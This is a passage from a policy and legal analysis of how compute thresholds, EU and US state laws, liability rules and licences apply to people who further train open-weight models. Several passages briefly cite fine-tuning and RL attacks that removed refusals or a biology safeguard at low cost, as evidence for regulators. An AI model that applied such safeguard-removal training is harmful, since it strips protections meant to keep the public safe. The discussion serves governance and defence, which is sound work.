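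The measure on fine-tuning attacks sets no compute budget. A developer could test its safeguards against only the 0.1% run and claim to have followed the measure, although the 30% run might defeat them. The Code is also unclear about whether training by an unrelated company triggers an update. The best reading is that it does if the releaser listed that kind of training among the conditions that would undermine its case and then learns that it has happened. The suggested monitoring methods, such as watching software repositories and public forums, would help the releaser learn of such training.

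But an updated report can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The Code's responses to an unacceptable risk include withdrawal and recall, which work only while the developer controls access to the model.

Publishing a model's weights can also reduce other developers' duties. The Code's commitment to protect models against theft doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights, so a strong open release ends this commitment for every weaker closed model.

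### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 went much further than the Code in making developers responsible for other people's training. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties.

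Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies that someone else had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with at least that much compute, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. For a starting model at the 10²⁶ threshold, 3 × 10²⁵ operations was 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third. Because the figure was fixed, it was only 3% for a starting model trained with 10²⁷ operations.

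The bill also required developers to be able to shut models down. The final version limited this to copies under the developer's control, because a developer who has published a model's weights cannot shut down every copy. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be equally dangerous.

SB 53, enacted a year later, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the rules on derivatives. Making a frontier model available for others to modify counts as deploying it, so an open release requires a transparency report. But SB 53 imposes no duty of reasonable care for versions that other people train.

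### Negligence and the modifier's choice

A victim can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. To win a negligence claim, they must generally prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Foreseeability matters at each stage, because nobody has to guard against dangers that a reasonable person would not have foreseen.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

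B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a modified model could cause $1 billion of damage. Testing the released model with a 0.1% run costs up to $25,000, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the damage by more than 1 in 40,000. Repeating the 30% run at $7.6 million would have to lower it by at least 0.76 percentage points, and repeating the 300% run at $76 million by 7.6 points. Courts rarely do this calculation, and nobody knows the probabilities. It still shows why a releaser would find it much harder to justify skipping the cheap test.

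The releaser's main defence would be that the modifier's decision broke the chain of causation. Someone else's deliberate crime often breaks the chain, but it may not if the risk of that crime was the reason for taking care. In the British case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers had left young offenders unsupervised on an island, and the offenders damaged a yacht while trying to escape. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. By contrast, in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to nearby buildings. The cinema's owners were not liable, partly because they didn't know that intruders had been starting fires there.

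A releaser has no control over the people who modify its model, so it resembles the cinema's owners more than the officers. Its position changes if its own tests show that a $25,000 training run produces a dangerous model, because it then knows about the danger. This gives releasers a reason not to test, though a court could treat the failure to run a cheap and well-known test as negligent in itself.

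The claimant would also have to show that the harm would not have happened without the release. The releaser could dispute this if the modifier could have done the same with another public model. This is the legal version of the argument about added risk. No court seems to have decided such a claim over open weights yet.

### Product liability: when is a released model a product?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies from 9 December 2026. Under it, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Software is a product however the manufacturer supplies it, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information, such as an e-book or bare source code, is not a product.

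Released weights do nothing until other software runs them, so a releaser could argue that they are only information. That argument is weaker once a company builds the weights into a product, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository isn't commercial in itself, but supplying it in return for money or for most uses of personal data is. A developer that gives away weights and sells access to the same model is a difficult case, because under the directive a free product can also be part of a business. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* describes Commission guidance on a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, under which earning money from services through the software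 counts as commercial. A court might still find that guidance persuasive when interpreting the directive.

It is also uncertain whether open-weight models count as open-source software. The directive describes such software in terms of openly shared source code, while the AI Act refers to weights and information about the model. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Kimi K2.5* lists public weights for that model but no training code. Such a model might meet the AI Act's condition on published material but not the directive's.

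If the exclusion applies, a victim can't use the directive against the releaser but can use it against a company that built the free model into a commercial product.

### Substantial modification

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. In the version published by the Council of the EU (2024), the test first looks to product-safety law for a definition of "substantial". If there is none, a modification is substantial when it

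1. changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and
2. creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

Compute is irrelevant to this fallback test. A run using 0.1% of the original model's training compute could qualify if it taught a harmless model something dangerous, although it would be far below the AI Act's one-third criterion for becoming a provider. A court would first have to decide whether that criterion counts as a product-safety threshold, which seems doubtful because it is only indicative and comes from guidelines.

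The more kinds of later training a releaser foresees in its risk assessment, the fewer of them count as substantial modifications. The modifier may still be liable, because a company that puts its own name on a product also counts as a manufacturer. Cursor, for example, sold Composer 2 under its own name.

A releaser can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and control includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to". An open licence expressly permits modification, but a court would probably still look for the releaser's involvement in the particular modification. A commercial agreement with the modifier would make that involvement easier to prove. A claimant could argue that the licence alone gives the releaser control over every modified version,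 but under this very broad reading, the separate rule on modifications outside the manufacturer's control would rarely apply to open models.

If the released model was already defective, a modifier's later act doesn't reduce what the releaser owes the victim, so the directive is stricter than negligence on this point. The victim can claim the full amount from either the releaser or the modifier, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. Warranty disclaimers in the licence don't affect the victim's claim.

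Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they didn't affect. This defence is easier to use for a repaired machine than for a neural network, because even if each RL step changes the stored values of only a few per cent of the parameters, it is hard to name a dangerous behaviour that thousands of steps could not have affected.

The directive is better suited to accidents than to catastrophic misuse. Suppose a company trains an open model to give medical advice and the advice injures a patient. The patient can claim compensation, and if the case is too technical for them to prove the defect, the court can presume it once they show that it is likely. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury and certain losses of property or data, so a company could not claim if someone used a modified model to attack its network. A model is also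 unlikely to count as defective merely because a criminal retrained it, since defectiveness depends on the safety that the public can expect in reasonably foreseeable use.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A particular company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Now that OpenAI has published a method of testing a model by training it to be dangerous, other releasers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have discovered such dangers.

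### National laws were still incomplete in November 2026

Member states must pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

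If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The court would apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

National rules will also differ in ways that affect releasers. Finland will not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. German courts will be able to order evidence from third parties as well as the defendant, so a person suing a modifier could ask for the releaser's test results, although the releaser could refuse to disclose trade secrets. A separate Italian decree, in force since 30 September, gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

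The United Kingdom is outside the directive, but its Law Commission proposed on 8 October that software and AI should count as products there too. The consultation runs until January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

The new rules cover only products first placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Kimi K2.5 came out in January, so the 1985 directive still applies to it. But if a company substantially modifies Kimi K2.5 and sells the result in 2027, it counts as a new product under the new rules. For the next few years, victims will often have a stronger claim against the modifier than against the releaser.

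### Tests, staged release and withheld checkpoints

A releaser that trains the model further before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, learns what a modifier with a similar budget could do. It can then fix any problems it finds, delay the release or publish a warning. The test also produces evidence of reasonable care. It is little help against the 300% modifier, because the releaser can't afford a training run that large.

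Staged release lets the releaser keep control of the model for longer. The Code of Practice suggests withholding the weights at first, starting with vetted users, and widening access as monitoring results come in. Meanwhile, defenders can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. Once the weights are public, the releaser benefits only from what it learned and fixed beforehand.

Some releasers publish the post-trained model but withhold the pretrained checkpoint it came from. The European Open Source AI Index found no such checkpoint for Kimi K2.5. Anyone training the model further then has to start from one that has already learned to refuse some requests and to answer in a particular way, which may make large changes harder.

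Withholding the pre-RL checkpoint is a weak safeguard. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with RL and lost little general ability. The missing checkpoint also didn't stop Cursor from putting a very large amount of training into a model based on Kimi K2.5, though its partnership may have given it access to weights that Moonshot had not published. Withholding the checkpoint also hinders research, because outsiders can't measure how much the developer's own RL added.

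### The Kimi licence and the naming of Composer 2

Licence terms can bind companies that have a reputation and assets to protect. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, with one extra condition. In the Kimi K2.5 version of that condition, as quoted by the forum user Tepix, any product that uses the model or a derivative must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

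Cursor didn't name Moonshot's Kimi model when it launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission from the company's blog "a miss", eWeek reported. Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and explained that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor was probably large enough for the condition to apply. In November 2025 it announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, or over $80 million a month. A mention in a blog post would not have met the condition, which concerns the user interface. But the partnership may have had its own unpublished terms, so the episode doesn't show that Cursor broke the licence.

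The condition may have given Moonshot some bargaining power, since a large company that doesn't want to display the name has a reason to negotiate. At launch it did not secure public credit, which came instead from users who examined the product. It also did not require Cursor to test the model for new dangers, record its compute or tell Moonshot what it was training. The missing name also mattered for regulation, because outsiders who didn't know the starting model couldn't add its compute to Cursor's.

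Moonshot adopted a stricter licence for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause for companies that sell access to models as a service. Such a company needs a separate agreement before using K3 or a derivative commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot could use these agreements to set conditions for large hosting companies, including on safety, but the clause itself concerns only commercial use.

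Kimi K3's stricter terms probably disqualify it from the AI Act exemption, even if it has no systemic risk, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines give a requirement for separate commercial licences as an example of a disqualifying restriction. Kimi K2.5 has a better case because the Act accepts licences that require credit for the original developer, though a condition that depends on user numbers leaves some doubt.

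A releaser could write a licence that requires modifiers to publish their added compute, repeat the safety tests and pass both duties on to the next modifier. This would help most with the 30% and 300% runs, which only well-funded organisations can carry out. Someone who spends $25,000 to make a model dangerous on purpose would ignore the licence.

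## Alternatives to a single threshold on total training compute

A threshold on total compute counts a FLOP of RL the same as a FLOP of pretraining, and does not depend on who did the training, what the model can do or how people use it. Each of the five proposals below would change one of these features.

### A lower limit for post-training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, including continued pretraining, would count as post-training.

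The lower limit is a response to open weights. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't stop people from using those copies but can stop large modifications to them.

Before a run above 10²² FLOP starts, the treaty's technical body would receive the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only methods on an approved list.

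A small developer could reach that level quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed. That is about 2,800 GPU-hours, which would cost $4,000 to $8,000 at Denain and Wu's prices. RL in 16-bit arithmetic at 10% utilisation would cost about ten times as much. Hosting inspectors from two countries could easily cost more than the training run.

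The treaty's hardware rules would affect open RL runs even more. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in declared facilities, and the definition of a set includes chips "networked to perform workloads together". INTELLECT-2's pool almost certainly exceeded that capacity, so under these rules its contributors could not have used their machines at home.

A separate limit on post-training compute would cover work that a cumulative total hides. R1's post-training used at most about 3% of its total compute, yet it comes close to the threshold of the proposed ban. But the amount of post-training compute is also a poor guide to danger. Thomson Reuters' model for legal work would be banned, going by its published figure, while O'Brien and colleagues undid a biology safeguard in a small model with less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The draft also doesn't specify whether successive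 runs on the same model count together toward the limit.

A country could adopt the lower limit without the ban and require only a report. That would make a mistaken classification much less costly.

### Weighting FLOP by the capability they buy

Effective compute is the training compute a developer would have needed to reach a model's performance without improvements in algorithms. It is attractive because the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year. Heim and Koessler consider it promising and suggest that companies use it internally, for instance to decide when to test a model during training, but they recommend that regulators not use it yet.

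The difficulty is choosing the weight. Take DeepSeek-R1, with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the starting model and, at the top of the estimated range, 10²³ for post-training. If each post-training FLOP has weight w, then

effective compute = 3 × 10²⁴ + w × 10²³.

The total passes the EU's 10²⁵ when w exceeds 70. Evidence from earlier sections supports very different weights:

| Basis for the weight | w | Effective compute | Above 10²⁵? |
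|---|---|---|---|
| Information per unit of compute, from Ord's estimate | 0.001 or less | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Plain count of operations | 1 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| AIME 2024 score, compared with Llama 3.1 405B | At least 370 | At least 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The last row assumes that matching R1 by pretraining alone would have taken more compute than Llama used, since Llama scored much lower on the test. A different test could produce a negative weight, because R1-Zero followed instructions worse than its starting model did.

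Weights for progress over time are just as uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The rate also depends heavily on the target chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for image-recognition models halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and about every three weeks at 88%.

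The developer would normally have to measure effective compute after training, because it depends on the finished model's performance. Outsiders would need access to the model, and perhaps to trade secrets, to check the result. A small developer that had to justify its own weight might need several comparison runs, which could cost more than the model. If the regulator published standard weights, the developer would only have to multiply its compute by them, but the regulator would first have to settle the disagreement in the table.

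### Official designation and capability tests

The EU already has an alternative to counting FLOP, because the Commission can designate individual models. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, these decisions are based on the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* includes the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. Heim and Koessler list the others, including the model's capabilities, its registered end users and its reach in the EU market. Under the annex, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach.

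According to a preamble to the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Commission has this power so that it can cover a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those that the threshold captures. R1 raised exactly this problem. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, but it isn't clear whether it has issued an alert yet.

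Under designation, a small developer takes on the duties for systemic risk only if the Commission chooses its model. Those duties could be a heavy burden for a company that spent a few hundred thousand dollars on training. The Commission's decision is also harder for the developer to predict than FLOP is to calculate. According to the text published by Hannes Snellman, the developer can request a reassessment only by giving new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

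Timing is a bigger weakness of user-number thresholds for open-weight models. User numbers exist only after release, when a designation can impose duties on the provider but can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The numbers may also miss most of the use, because people who download weights don't have to register with the releaser.

A law could instead require every developer to test its model before release and base the developer's duties on the results. Heim and Koessler note that capabilities are more closely related to risk than compute is, but that tests are expensive, sensitive to the exact prompts and easier to manipulate. A low score also doesn't limit how capable later training can make the model. If the law applied to everyone who modifies a model, someone who had spent $5,000 on RL might have to pay more than that for expert tests in biology and hacking.

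### Rules based on the company

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As in California and New York, the revenue test applies only to developers that have a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The engrossed text of the bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, divides the duties as follows, though the signed act may differ in detail:

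| Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any revenue | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework and annual independent audits from 2028, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |

The revenue test has practical advantages. A company's accounts exist before training starts, an official can check them without understanding the model, and a company of that size can afford audits. A small developer above the compute threshold would mainly have to write reports.

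CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that opponents worried the law would still reach smaller companies that build on open models. That could happen if the original model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and that compute counted toward the smaller company's total. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law counts both the original training run and material modifications. But the law, like California's, is unclear about whether a company that modifies a model must have used that much compute itself.

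The Illinois bill improves on California's law for distributed runs by defining a "person" to include a joint venture, an association or a "group of persons acting in concert". An informal group that trained a frontier model together could therefore count as a developer, even if no member had used 10²⁶ operations alone.

A purely company-based rule would drop the compute test and cover everything a large AI company trains. This would avoid arguments about rollouts and starting models, but a company's revenue shows whether it can afford compliance, not whether it can cause harm. The rule could miss a dangerous model trained by a start-up with no revenue but a well-funded investor, while requiring a large publisher to report on a tool that summarises contracts.

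### Counting the compute used to run models

Training thresholds leave out inference compute, the compute used to run a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging frontier-AI code, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute.

Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference compute by ten often helps as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 10⁰·⁷, or about five. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute might therefore perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. The evidence behind the rule is consistent with exponents from 0.5 to 1, which would put the equivalent training compute between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP. Many methods also stop improving well before inference compute reaches 10,000 times the usual amount.

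*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track large amounts of inference and compare them with the compute used to train the model. Small developers would have little to do if the cloud company did the reporting. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and gives 10²⁰ FLOP per second as an example of a legal cap on inference. Reaching that rate would take about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so the cap would affect only very large operations.

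A cumulative total that included inference would mostly measure how much a model is used. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one, so inference overtakes pretraining once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it was pretrained on. For R1, that is about 44 trillion tokens. A busy chat service could generate that many answering harmless questions, while a dangerous task might need only a tiny fraction of that number. Ord objects that such a rule would regulate particular uses, whereas current thresholds single out dangerous models.

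Reporting by customer or by task would be more informative but would reveal more about what people do with the model. Ansari stresses this privacy problem and finds that the available monitoring tools depend heavily on the cooperation of the company running the model. These tools don't cover people who run open weights on their own hardware.

Inference reports could still help regulators count the compute used for RL, because rollouts are a form of inference. Fireworks AI generated the rollouts for Composer 2 in the cloud, so its report could have included the compute they used, which the Commission's narrower training measure may leave out. These reports would not have covered INTELLECT-2 contributors who used gaming cards at home.

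### The same four runs under each proposal

None of the four runs is known to have caused serious harm, so the comparison relies on a rough distinction between consequential and harmless runs. INTELLECT-2 barely changed its starting model and is a fair example of a harmless run. R1 and Composer 2 are consequential because their training produced strong general reasoning or programming ability. Thomson-1.0-Large made large gains in legal work, but it is a specialised model that a regulator would probably give low priority.

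The first row assumes that the starting models existed before the treaty. The fourth row is the actual Illinois rule, and the fifth is a hypothetical rule based only on revenue.

| Proposal | INTELLECT-2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Thomson-1.0-Large | Composer 2 | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10²³ for post-training, approval above 10²² | Probably needs approval | Needs approval, close to the ban | Banned by its published figure, perhaps not by token count | Banned | Catches harmless runs |
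| Effective compute above 10²⁵ | Covered if w is above about 80 | Covered if w is above 70–270 | Covered if w is above 14–140 | Probably covered at w = 1 | Can go wrong either way, and the result comes after training |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Unlikely | Plausible | Unlikely | Plausible, if not already presumed | Usually comes after release |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Misses consequential runs |
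| Revenue above $500 million alone | Almost certainly not covered | Unclear | Covered | Probably covered from 2027 | Catches harmless runs and misses small companies |
| Reports of cloud inference | Cloud copies only | Cloud copies only | Cloud use | Cloud use | Comes during use and misses local copies |

The revenue entry for Cursor is uncertain. Its annualised revenue was above $1 billion in November 2025, but the company may have earned less than $500 million during that calendar year. Its 2026 revenue very probably passed $500 million.

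Only the treaty's limit would require a decision on R1 before its post-training began, and it would also require one on INTELLECT-2. Raising the approval line from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP would leave out INTELLECT-2, but probably R1 too. No line based on post-training compute alone can reliably separate them, because the highest estimate for INTELLECT-2, 8 × 10²² FLOP, falls within the range for R1, about 3 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP.

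### Combining the rules

Capability tests can correct some of the errors of a first filter based on compute, as Heim and Koessler propose, but only for models above its threshold. If that threshold were the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, testers would probably examine Composer 2 and might clear it, but they would not examine R1.

Coverage also depends on whether a law requires all of its conditions to be met or only one. SB 315's main duties require both high compute and high revenue, so adding the revenue test can only reduce the number of companies covered. That protects small developers but misses more models. Covering models that meet either of two conditions misses fewer models but can burden more small developers.

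Ord suggests a combination of the second kind, which would cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower line, such as 10²⁴, if post-training had taught them to make good use of long inference. All four runs, including INTELLECT-2, would probably qualify. Ord acknowledges that the rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut. The rule would also cover most of the strong open reasoning models now available, so attaching expensive duties to it would be hard to justify.

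A broad filter is more reasonable if the first step takes little work. For example, a developer could file a short declaration if the model's cumulative compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP or its post-training compute exceeds 10²² FLOP. The declaration would list the starting model, the added compute and the skills trained. The regulator could then ask for capability tests if the training targeted a dangerous field or produced an unusually large gain. Prime Intellect already had most of the records it would need. DeepSeek would have filed before releasing R1, so someone could have tested the model while its weights were still private.

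The regulator would still need the power to designate models that the declaration missed, and could decide who pays for the tests based on revenue. A small company might then spend a few hours on paperwork for most runs. However, the declaration only works if developers describe their own training accurately, and they would need a definition of "unusually large gain" that they could apply before release.

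Even the 10²² threshold would miss many modifications that need little compute. Lowering it to 10¹⁹ would cover O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, but would also require declarations from students and hobbyists who fine-tune small models at home. At that scale, testing the starting model before release is more practical than registering everyone who might train it.
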